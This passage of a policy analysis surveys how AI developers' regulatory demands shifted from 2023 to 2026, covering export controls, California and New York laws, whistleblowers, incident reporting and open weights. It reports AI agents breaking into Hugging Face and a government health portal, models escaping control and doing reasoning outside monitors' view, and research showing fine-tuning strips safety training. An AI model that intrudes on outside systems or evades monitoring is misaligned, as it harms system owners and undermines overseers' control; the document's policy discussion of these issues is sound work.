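Amodei's next major essay, published on 30 November, set out five principles for legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* paraphrases. Developers would assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it. Embedded evaluators would work inside each company. Companies would have to wait before using a powerful new model to help build its successor, and they would have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

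The November proposal mostly combined the June and September requests, with two important changes. First, a statute would impose the limits on pace, whereas in September companies were to agree on them among themselves with government help. Second, the proposal also covered models that a company trains and uses only internally, whereas the June one had concentrated on public release. This second change fits the summer's events, since OpenAI's agents had caused trouble during training and testing, before any release. In the passages thezvi quotes, Amodei adds that federal law should set a minimum and leave most stricter state laws in force, and that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness.

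Amodei opens *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by arguing that everything is happening faster and that AI is overtaking people in one field after another, rather than by citing a new incident. According to VandeHei and Allen, Anthropic disclosed the same day that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to last for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group.

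Anthropic had also begun to follow parts of the plan. Six METR researchers had been working there as embedded evaluators since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said the company's 14-day waiting period could get longer.

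### OpenAI asks for licences, then for relief, then for limits

OpenAI's demands did not rise steadily. In early 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said the company would act as if the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI generally smarter than people, were existential. To address those risks, the company favoured releasing gradually stronger models so that society could adapt while the stakes were still fairly low. On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman went further and told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license models above a certain level of capability.

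Six days later, in *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI proposed international inspections only for projects above a high capability threshold. It said that companies and open-source projects should be free to build anything below that threshold without licences or audits. OpenAI considered the risks of existing models comparable to those of other internet technologies. Altman's request therefore sounded strict, but it was aimed at future systems and would have placed few new burdens on the products OpenAI was then selling.

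When the White House was collecting ideas for a national AI plan in March 2025, OpenAI asked for federal preemption of the growing number of state AI bills. In return, developers would cooperate voluntarily with the federal government. By November, OpenAI was warning of "potentially catastrophic" risks from superintelligence, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. It asked for shared safety principles among developers, testing before deployment, and international cooperation similar to that on building codes.

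After its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI again called for binding national rules on 9 September 2026, three days before Amodei's essay. Altman then agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to admit embedded evaluators too. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, adds that OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would make such evaluators compulsory. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman welcomed a federal framework but said that OpenAI could start work on safety without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption.

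Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence on 30 November. One reason they gave was that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman says part of the problem is that researchers now check a model by reading the reasoning it writes out, but advanced models may do more of their computation without writing it down. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* traces the proposal to a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wanted shared measures of progress and of how well developers can monitor their models.

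OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives a deeper reason for a limit. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that wants what its makers want, may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding. Amodei hopes to gain time for safety work, after which development can continue. On OpenAI's argument, a limit would still be needed even if safety work succeeded completely. But the company says the limits can rise as confidence in safety techniques increases and as people's own abilities grow.

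OpenAI also argued that shared standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, to its own detriment, without knowing whether its rivals were being equally careful. A company would make this argument whether it was really frightened or had been forced to stop and wanted its rivals to stop too.

### Hassabis's plan for a standards body

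Google DeepMind's position changed more abruptly. In November 2024, Hassabis and Manyika (2024) wanted a regulatory framework that "fosters innovation" and advances AI's opportunities, as they wrote in *AI will help us understand very fabric of reality*. On 14 July 2026, Hassabis asked the United States to create a watchdog that would screen the most advanced models and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers mounted (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

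Hassabis modelled the watchdog on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Under the plan described in ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, benchmarks would determine which models count as frontier models, and start-ups and universities working below that level would be exempt. Developers would hand over new models 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Hassabis wanted the United States to lead because of its technical and economic standing, and hoped that international standards would follow. The month before, China had called for a global organisation open to every country.

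Hassabis's main reason for his demands, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, is that AGI is probably only a few years away. He also thinks AI is improving faster than society's understanding of its risks, according to The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years*. He names cyberattacks and biological threats as risks, and expects autonomous systems to need stronger safeguards later.

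Hassabis's position did change after 2024, though his article that year mainly promoted AI's value to science and was not a full statement of policy. Both times he was confident that human ingenuity could solve the technical problems. In 2024 he assumed there would be "enough time and care", but in 2026 he wrote that developers would succeed only if they gave themselves the time, and he no longer expected the race between companies to allow it.

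Some people who feared AI more than Hassabis does were disappointed. In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, thezvi quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction from AI. Soares complained that the new body would find out whether models were dangerous but had no plan for what to do next. This is a little harsh, since Hassabis did suggest a coordinated slowdown and eventually barring models that fail. Soares also objected to the remark that "experts disagree" because it hides how much their estimates differ. Some put the chance of total catastrophe at about 5%, others at 50% or more.

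By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body. Rubio-Licht, citing a CNN report, says the talks grew out of Hassabis's essay and began before that month's alarm.

### Microsoft, xAI and Meta

In November 2025, Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, announced a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence", with safety guardrails that the company would design itself. A year later he said there is "no path forward without regulation", VandeHei and Allen report.

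Elon Musk, who leads xAI, signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and launched the company the same year. He answered Amodei's September essay with "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this backed Amodei's argument without committing Musk to any policy. He soon proposed that American developers and three or four Chinese ones test one another's models before release.

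Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown. He had heard about the same summer incidents as the others.

| Date | Developer | Demand | Reason given | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI | Licences for the most capable models; international inspection of superintelligence projects | Future systems could pose an existential risk | ChatGPT had become a success |
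| March 2025 | OpenAI | Federal preemption of state AI laws | Differing state rules would slow American developers | A new US administration had taken office |
| 2025 to early 2026 | Anthropic | Transparency laws | The danger was serious but its form unclear | Models had improved, without a clear demonstration of danger |
| November 2025 | OpenAI | Shared standards and testing before deployment | Superintelligence could be catastrophic | Several companies had started superintelligence projects |
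| 10 June 2026 | Anthropic | Mandatory outside testing and a government power to block | Frontier models' ability in cyberattacks | Claude Mythos Preview |
| 14 July 2026 | Google DeepMind | A US standards body, voluntary at first | AGI is near and progress is outrunning understanding | The White House had restricted exports of Anthropic models |
| 9–15 September 2026 | OpenAI | Mandatory national rules and embedded evaluators | The frontier needs pacing | OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face |
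| 12 September 2026 | Anthropic | Embedded evaluators and pacing | AI is speeding up its own development; the Hugging Face incident | Several companies had disclosed break-ins by their models |
| Mid-September 2026 | xAI | Developers test one another's models | Agreement with Amodei's warning | Amodei's essay |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | Five principles for a federal law | AI is advancing too fast for safety work | A share listing and a congressional election |
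| 30 November 2026 | OpenAI | Limits on superintelligence; proof of safeguards at each threshold | Models are harder to monitor and may pass beyond human control | Pachocki's essay |
| 30 November 2026 | Google DeepMind | A global pact on human control | Humans must always control AI | The British prime minister's appeal |
| Early December 2026 | Microsoft | Regulation | There is no way forward without it | The other developers' statements |

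### New evidence or good timing?

Anthropic's June request is the one most plausibly made in response to evidence. Mythos Preview showed something new, Amodei named it as his reason, and the request addressed it. But Anthropic had filed a draft for a share listing early that month, and it released Claude Fable 5, the first public model in the Mythos class, in the same week as Amodei's essay, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes. Saying that a company's products are strategically important to nations can be good publicity before a share sale. Still, the alarm has some independent support, since the White House temporarily banned exports of both Mythos and Fable on security grounds, even though it was not selling shares and generally disliked regulating AI.

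That export ban may also help explain Hassabis's plan. The plan appeared two days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so it cannot have been a response to public alarm over the incident. He wrote it after the government had begun to intervene in releases and was pressing developers to submit models a month in advance. A standards body with published tests would make such interventions more predictable, which would help any company about to release a model. He may have wanted that predictability as well as more safety, though he has given only safety as his reason.

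Anthropic's leader, Amodei, asked everyone to slow down in September, when the timing was convenient for his company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race. It had reported two profitable quarters in a row, was preparing its share sale and put its total potential market at $30 trillion. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned with a public warning about AI. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, adds that because two American companies were so far ahead, Amodei could propose slowing down without much fear of losing to China. He also notes that some readers saw Amodei's essay as marketing for the share sale.

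Amodei openly acknowledges commercial interests. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also argues that a leading company can more easily get its rivals to adopt safer practices, but admits that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. A company could therefore make this request out of fear or to protect its lead, and we cannot tell which from the timing.

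The other companies' reactions are better evidence of whether a lead over rivals explains who wants pacing. If it did, the companies behind should have resisted. Google DeepMind and xAI, which Alberto says were well behind, supported Amodei, while Meta did not. But a company that is behind might also welcome a rule that slows the leaders, so commercial position can explain support from almost any company and therefore predicts very little. Supporting Amodei also committed Hassabis and Musk to little, since neither had promised to slow down.

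OpenAI's change in September is harder to attribute to a share sale, because the company said it was holding off on going public that year while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News. Its own agents had caused the incident, which gave it reason to be frightened but also to repair its reputation. Backing rules that bind every developer equally would help with that repair.

Anthropic's shares were already trading by 30 November, so the essay could not have been meant to sell the offering, although a public company still cares about its share price. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that the shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before and rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement. Investors apparently did not mind the plan, but the rise is little evidence of why Amodei proposed it.

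The election better explains the date. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, describes the essay as part of Anthropic's preparations for Democratic control of Congress from January 2027. Punto Informatico writes that a law may be more likely under the new majority, though President Trump could still veto it. One would expect a company that sees a chance to get a law through Congress to publish a five-part outline for a bill. But Amodei had already given his main reasons for pacing in September, before the vote, so the election better explains why he turned them into proposed legislation in November than why he wanted to slow down at all.

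OpenAI between 2023 and 2025 is the clearest exception to the idea that more capable models lead to stronger demands. Its models improved enormously, yet it went from proposing licences to seeking relief from state laws. The change of government probably explains more of this shift than OpenAI's earlier position on licences does. In 2023 senators were inviting proposals for regulation, and in 2025 the White House wanted to hear about removing it. OpenAI could say, with support from its 2023 paper, that it had only ever wanted licences for much stronger systems, but that doesn't explain why it wanted fewer state rules as those systems got closer.

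## Who wants AI work kept secret, and who wants it disclosed?

In the June 2026 essay that called for binding tests, Amodei asked for both secrecy and disclosure. He wanted developers to guard their model weights, regularly try to break through their own defences, and work with the government against the most capable attackers. He also wanted them to report safety incidents promptly. These requests are compatible because legislators mainly need to know what a model did, which developers can report without revealing the weights a thief would need.

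The conflict arises when attackers and defenders could use the same information. Suppose a developer finds that its model can break into a common type of hospital computer. If the developer explains how, criminals can attack before the hospitals repair their machines. If it keeps quiet, the hospitals won't know that anything needs repairing, and criminals may find the flaw anyway with another model. Greater fear of the attack strengthens the case for both secrecy and disclosure. The better choice depends on whether the flaw can be fixed, how quickly, and how soon attackers would find it on their own. Software makers can often fix a flaw within weeks, but a vaccine against a new virus takes much longer, so publishing instructions for making the virus would mostly help attackers.

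### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI first faced this choice in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that looks harmless now. GPT-2 could continue a passage of text in fairly convincing prose. OpenAI announced it but published only the smallest of four versions. The largest had 1.5 billion weights, about twelve times as many. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, OpenAI explained that people might use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online or automate spam.

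OpenAI released the larger versions in May, August and November, and outside researchers studied them in the meantime. A Cornell team asked readers to rate how credible the text was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 of the next largest version, which suggested that withholding the full model did little to protect the public. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November, when it published the full version.

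Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and complained that nobody could check its claims without the model. In August, six months after OpenAI withheld GPT-2, two researchers from Brown University published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Their copy showed that a developer can keep a capability from the public only until somebody else builds it. Nothing terrible followed the release, though GPT-2 may simply have been too weak to do much harm.

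### RAND's five security levels

Withholding a model also does little good if someone can steal it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing employees. They also defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it should stop.

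| Level | Attacker it should stop | What the attacker can spend on one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | About ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state-backed hackers | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
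| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

With the levels defined this way, a developer has to say whom it expects to keep out, whereas "We take security seriously" could describe any level. A company at level 3 should be able to keep its weights from a criminal gang, but probably not from a foreign intelligence service that badly wants them.

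The RAND team recommended storing fewer copies of the weights, keeping them on closely monitored systems, and giving fewer people access. These measures cost money and slow down the researchers who work with the weights every day. The team thought a developer would need help from national security agencies to reach level 5. So a company that fears theft by China has a reason to seek the American government's help, even if it would rather not have regulators involved in its work.

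### Who may use a dangerous model

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it could quickly find and exploit critical security flaws. OpenAI released its cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in tiers. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026), both companies were working to give federal agencies access, and both briefed congressional staff in classified sessions. The public knew that the models were dangerous, officials learned more, and selected users got access to the models. This arrangement is meant to let defenders find and repair the flaws before attackers have a comparable tool.

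But someone has to decide who counts as a defender. A letter from the Office of Congressman Latta cites press reports that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access to Mythos, and that unauthorised users had already gained access. A small water company without access gets no head start, but each new user gives thieves another way to reach the model.

Outsiders could not easily see the government's part in these decisions. In August the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) published a letter in which senators asked which agencies and officials decide on a model's release, its export and its use by foreign nationals. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in testing, and how a company could contest a decision. The answers would not have told an attacker anything useful, since officials can publish the rules for who gets a model and still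 keep the model secret.

### Keeping chips from China

Security rules for model weights don't stop a rival from training its own model, so the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These export controls are meant to make training a frontier model slower and more expensive for someone who already knows how, not to keep that knowledge secret.

The US then loosened its policy in December 2025, when the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped.

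A year later Congress was about to tighten the rules again. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that by early December 2026 the responsible leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, which Congress had still to pass:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation above the H200, for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe a draft with a permanent ban on the most advanced chips, so the terms may still have been moving.
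- The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies had called this untested and possibly infeasible. Then, in the week of a Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some of its foreign customers to use its own tracking software.
- The Match Act would further restrict the chipmaking equipment that companies such as ASML, a Dutch manufacturer, can sell to China. Legislators softened a ban on servicing machines already there, so that companies would need American permission instead.

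The Commerce Department had meanwhile acted against Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries. Its rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the same rule formally removed a January 2025 export control on the weights of advanced models, which the administration had already said it would not enforce. This seems odd, because a rival with a stolen or exported model doesn't have to train its own. A practical reason may be that weights can be sent over the internet, which makes them harder to control than chips, which officials can count at a border.

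Anthropic and OpenAI support all three bills, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Neither company sells chips, and both would benefit if Chinese competitors had fewer of them, so their support is weak evidence of fear. Nvidia's opposition also serves its own interests. In 2025 it led successful lobbying against the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips.

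Nvidia has a serious argument that if it cannot sell in China, its competitor Huawei gets a protected home market where it can grow and improve its chips. The United States could then gain a few years but permanently lose its influence over the chip supply. Beijing objects to the bills for other reasons, and in July denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

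Views in Congress on chip export controls changed for reasons that had little to do with what AI models can do. In the autumn of 2026, reports linked Nvidia's Jensen Huang to a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence and who had been an executive at one of Nvidia's customers. Huang said he never believed she was a spy and maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law, but conceded under oath that some of its chips had ended up in China. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes Republican leaders who had mostly kept quiet about the H200 sales and now favoured restrictions. They had learned about Nvidia and about how well the controls worked, but their estimate of the danger from Chinese AI may not have changed.

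### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislators first sought much more than disclosure. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut down the model copies they controlled, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue violators.

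Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers whose work made modern AI possible, supported the bill, as did Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, along with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress. OpenAI wanted the federal government to set such rules. Makers of open-weight models feared that a court would hold them responsible for what other people did with those models. After legislators dropped a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

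Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security because a smaller model might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. The group's 2025 report recommended more transparency, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers.

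Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept the disclosure requirements but dropped the shutdown requirement and the duty to withhold a dangerous model. Legislators also removed a draft requirement for outside audits starting in 2030. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

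Anthropic backed the bill, while OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had made similar commitments to the federal government or under European rules. Some industry groups opposed it, but the opposition was much weaker than the year before, probably because a company can publish a safety policy without changing its release date.

Even this disclosure law leaves much secret. Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the public has no right to see them. Developers may black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they explain why and keep the full version for five years. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a published account of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But the developer first decides what is too dangerous to publish, and it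 may also find that information embarrassing.

New York's RAISE Act was narrowed in a similar way. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a repeated violation from $30 million to $3 million. The act kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and New York will have an office to oversee developers. The act takes effect in January 2027.

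### Employees who want to warn people

Developers choose what their published policies reveal, and employees often know more. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report crimes, and that many of the dangers they worried about broke no law. Confidentiality agreements kept them from telling anyone outside their companies. A few weeks earlier, journalists had reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company, a practice that OpenAI then abandoned.

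The signatories wanted companies to stop punishing criticism and to let employees report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation. If that failed, they wanted employees to be able to go public, while taking care not to release trade secrets unnecessarily. SB 53 gave them part of this by protecting certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. That list does not include outside safety groups.

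OpenAI later fired three safety researchers after such conversations. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that the company had checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. They denied ever giving its confidential information to an outsider. In October 2026, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for firing them.

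The facts are in dispute, but any developer's efforts to prevent theft could also discourage staff from raising concerns. RAND's third security level covers attacks by insiders, so a company that takes theft seriously has to watch its own staff. Employees who know their employer is watching will hesitate to warn anyone, even about something the public ought to know.

Internal warnings do not always work either. In the same letter, House Democrats, citing *The New York Times*, wrote that two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so that models could ship on time. The legislators added that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its answer to an earlier letter.

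### Reporting incidents within 48 hours

For much of the second half of 2026, members of Congress tried to find out what had happened inside OpenAI and Anthropic. The office of Congressman Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked OpenAI to publish the logs of the Hugging Face incident. On 10 August, the office complained that Anthropic had not released the logs of break-ins by its own models either (Office of Congressman Casar, 2026). Casar later said neither company was willing to provide the information he had requested.

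Outsiders need logs of what the agents did, step by step, to check a company's explanation, but the logs may also show how to get past the company's defences. A company can satisfy people who trust an independent investigator by letting that investigator read the logs and publish the findings, much as METR did after the Hugging Face break-in.

In September, ten House members from both parties warned that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern". They noted that OpenAI had been unaware of the break-in for about a week, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Three House Democrats gave five developers until 2 October to list all their models' attempts to reach outside systems. Their examples included an OpenAI agent that reached confidential data on an Australian government health portal in June,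 which the company did not report in time, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep etti*.

House Democratic committee leaders went further and asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about every misalignment or safety incident within 48 hours of detecting it, National Law Review reports. Misalignment means a model pursues something its makers did not intend. The request is not legally binding, but from January 2027 the same politicians will control House committees that can issue subpoenas.

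A report due within 48 hours would reach Congress while a rogue agent might still be running, so officials could warn its other targets. It would also be incomplete and sometimes wrong, since OpenAI needed weeks to understand what its agents had done. California's 15-day deadline allows a better account, but the incident is probably over by then. A short notice followed by a full report would give legislators both an early warning and a better account.

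The reporting deadline matters less than what counts as an incident and whether anyone notices it. Under SB 53, loss of control generally counts only if it kills or injures someone, although a model deceiving its developer can also count if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Under that definition, it is arguable whether the Hugging Face break-in was reportable. Requiring reports of "every misalignment incident" would be too broad, because models misbehave in small ways all the time and Congress could get more reports than it can handle. And if the deadline runs from detection, companies have an incentive not to look for incidents. The developer with the best monitoring will have the most to report, and may look like the most dangerous.

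Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups told the Senate on 16 September that companies had not been fully open about unreleased models escaping their control. They argued that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards, including compulsory independent audits. Their position is close to Amodei's view that disclosure was a first step, but he thought it had achieved its purpose, while the campaigners thought companies had abused it.

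### Should developers publish the weights?

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives outsiders more than a report or a log would. Anyone can test the model without asking permission, study how it works internally, or adapt it to a new use. A hospital can run it without sending patients' records to another company. If the developer raises its prices or shuts down, users still have the model. Supporters of publishing weights also worry that if only three or four companies possess the strongest AI, those companies and their governments will decide what everyone else may do with it.

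The main objection is that a developer cannot enforce its safeguards on someone else's computer. Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish demonstrated this in 2023 with *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. They gave a Meta model a little extra training on a single processor for less than $200, and it then refused only about 1% of harmful requests in two sets of tests. When the developer of a closed model discovers something like this, it can block the user or repair the model. Nobody can recall an open model, so a staged release like GPT-2's helps only before the last stage.

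Defenders of open weights reply that the danger should be compared with what attackers can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, calls the added danger marginal risk. If a criminal can get the same help from a search engine or a closed model, open weights add little risk. Kapoor and his colleagues found that existing research was too thin to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. That was a fair criticism of the alarm about the models of 2024, but it gets weaker as developers find new abilities they consider too dangerous to sell to the public. An open model that matched Mythos Preview would give attackers help they couldn't get from a search engine.

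Developers may be able to keep some dangerous knowledge out of their models. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered material related to biological weapons out of the text they used to train models. The filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' other abilities, and the models resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge. They could still use such information if someone supplied it in a prompt. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, because a model that writes good code has already learned most of what it needs to attack software.

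Among the companies, Meta has become more cautious about open models. In a 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". It still joined the 2026 appeal against broad restrictions. Mistral, a French developer, publishes many of its models and offers European customers an alternative to American suppliers. Nvidia also publishes models.

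Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, publish the weights of many of their strongest models. This wins them users abroad, who supply the chips to run the models. It has also alarmed Congress. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026) describes an inquiry that had sent questions about Chinese models to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes a coding tool. The committee also relays a White House official's statement that Moonshot may have run a covert platform for distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. If it did, keeping weights secret protects a model only partly, because a rival can still learn a good deal by asking the model questions.

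An American ban on releasing open models would bind Meta and Nvidia, but people could still download Chinese ones. The ban's value would depend on how far American models were ahead of Chinese ones, or on an agreement with China.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in late 2024 that the best open models had matched the benchmark scores of closed models 5 to 22 months later. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it estimated the average delay at about three months. If those figures applied to Mythos Preview, an open model of similar ability would appear between July 2026 and February 2028, which is too wide a range to plan around. Both estimates also predate the 2026 models and measure general ability, and hacking ability may follow a different pattern. Still, restricted access looks more like a way to gain months for repairs than a permanent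 solution.

### Four people and a water pump

In a hypothetical case, a developer's testers find on 1 March that an unreleased model can take over a control system that many water companies use to run their pumps. The manufacturer can fix the flaw, but the fix will take about two months to reach most of the pumps.

An official at a security agency wants to be told everything privately that same day, including the exact method. She wants the public told nothing, and the weights heavily guarded, until the water companies have repaired their pumps. She may also have an unstated reason for secrecy, since intelligence agencies sometimes save a flaw to use against foreign targets.

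The developer's head of safety agrees about the method and tells the agency and the manufacturer within a few days. He plans to release the model in May, with a document stating that it has strong cyber abilities and describing the safeguards in general terms. He would rather not mention water pumps, because frightened customers might leave and rivals might learn what to aim for.

An academic who studies computer security wants enough detail to repeat the test, including how often the model failed. Otherwise she cannot tell whether the model has a general ability to attack industrial equipment or succeeded once by chance. She will wait for the details until the flaw is repaired. Researchers in her field already tell the manufacturer about a flaw privately and publish after a fixed period. Project Zero, Google's team that looks for security flaws, generally allows 90 days.

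A campaigner wants the public to hear within 48 hours that the model has this ability, and he wants to know who will decide whether to release it. He does not need to know the method. He does not trust the developer to describe its own model. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, gives him a reason in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* by saying that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that their behavior is getting harder to understand. The campaigner also wants legal protection for any employee who speaks up if the company stays silent.

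They could agree on most of a timetable. The agency and the manufacturer would get the method at once, Congress would get a confidential notice within 48 hours, and the academic could publish in June. They would still argue about how specific the first public announcement should be. An attacker who read that a model can take over water pumps would know where to look, even without the method. A vaguer announcement that a model can attack some industrial equipment would help him less, but it would also give residents and water companies less reason to act.

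If the model had designed a dangerous virus instead, there would be no repair to wait for, so the academic's date might never arrive. She would probably have to study the result in a secure facility, and the official's case for secrecy would be much stronger. If the model had tried to copy itself out of the company's computers, the campaigner would have the better case, because criminals would learn little from hearing about the attempt, while other developers could check their own models for the same behavior.

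## Who should test AI models, and who should be able to block them?

The four people in the water-pump case argued about who should hear of a dangerous test result. They all assumed that the developer had tested the model honestly and would decide for itself whether to release it. Several bills before Congress in late 2026 would change how models are tested, who decides whether to release them, or both.

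The power to test an AI model is separate from the power to block its release. An auditor can find a serious danger without being able to stop the release, and an official who can stop it may know only what the developer has told her. Arrangements range roughly from leaving both powers with the developer to taking both away from it.

### From self-assessment to licensing

In self-assessment, the developer pays its own testers and decides how much access they get and what to do about the results. Its staff know the model best and can start testing months before outsiders hear of it, but the company loses money if they find something serious. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, adds in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* that a company that holds a model back may fall behind one that doesn't. Even a conscientious developer will then find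 it hard to keep restraining itself.

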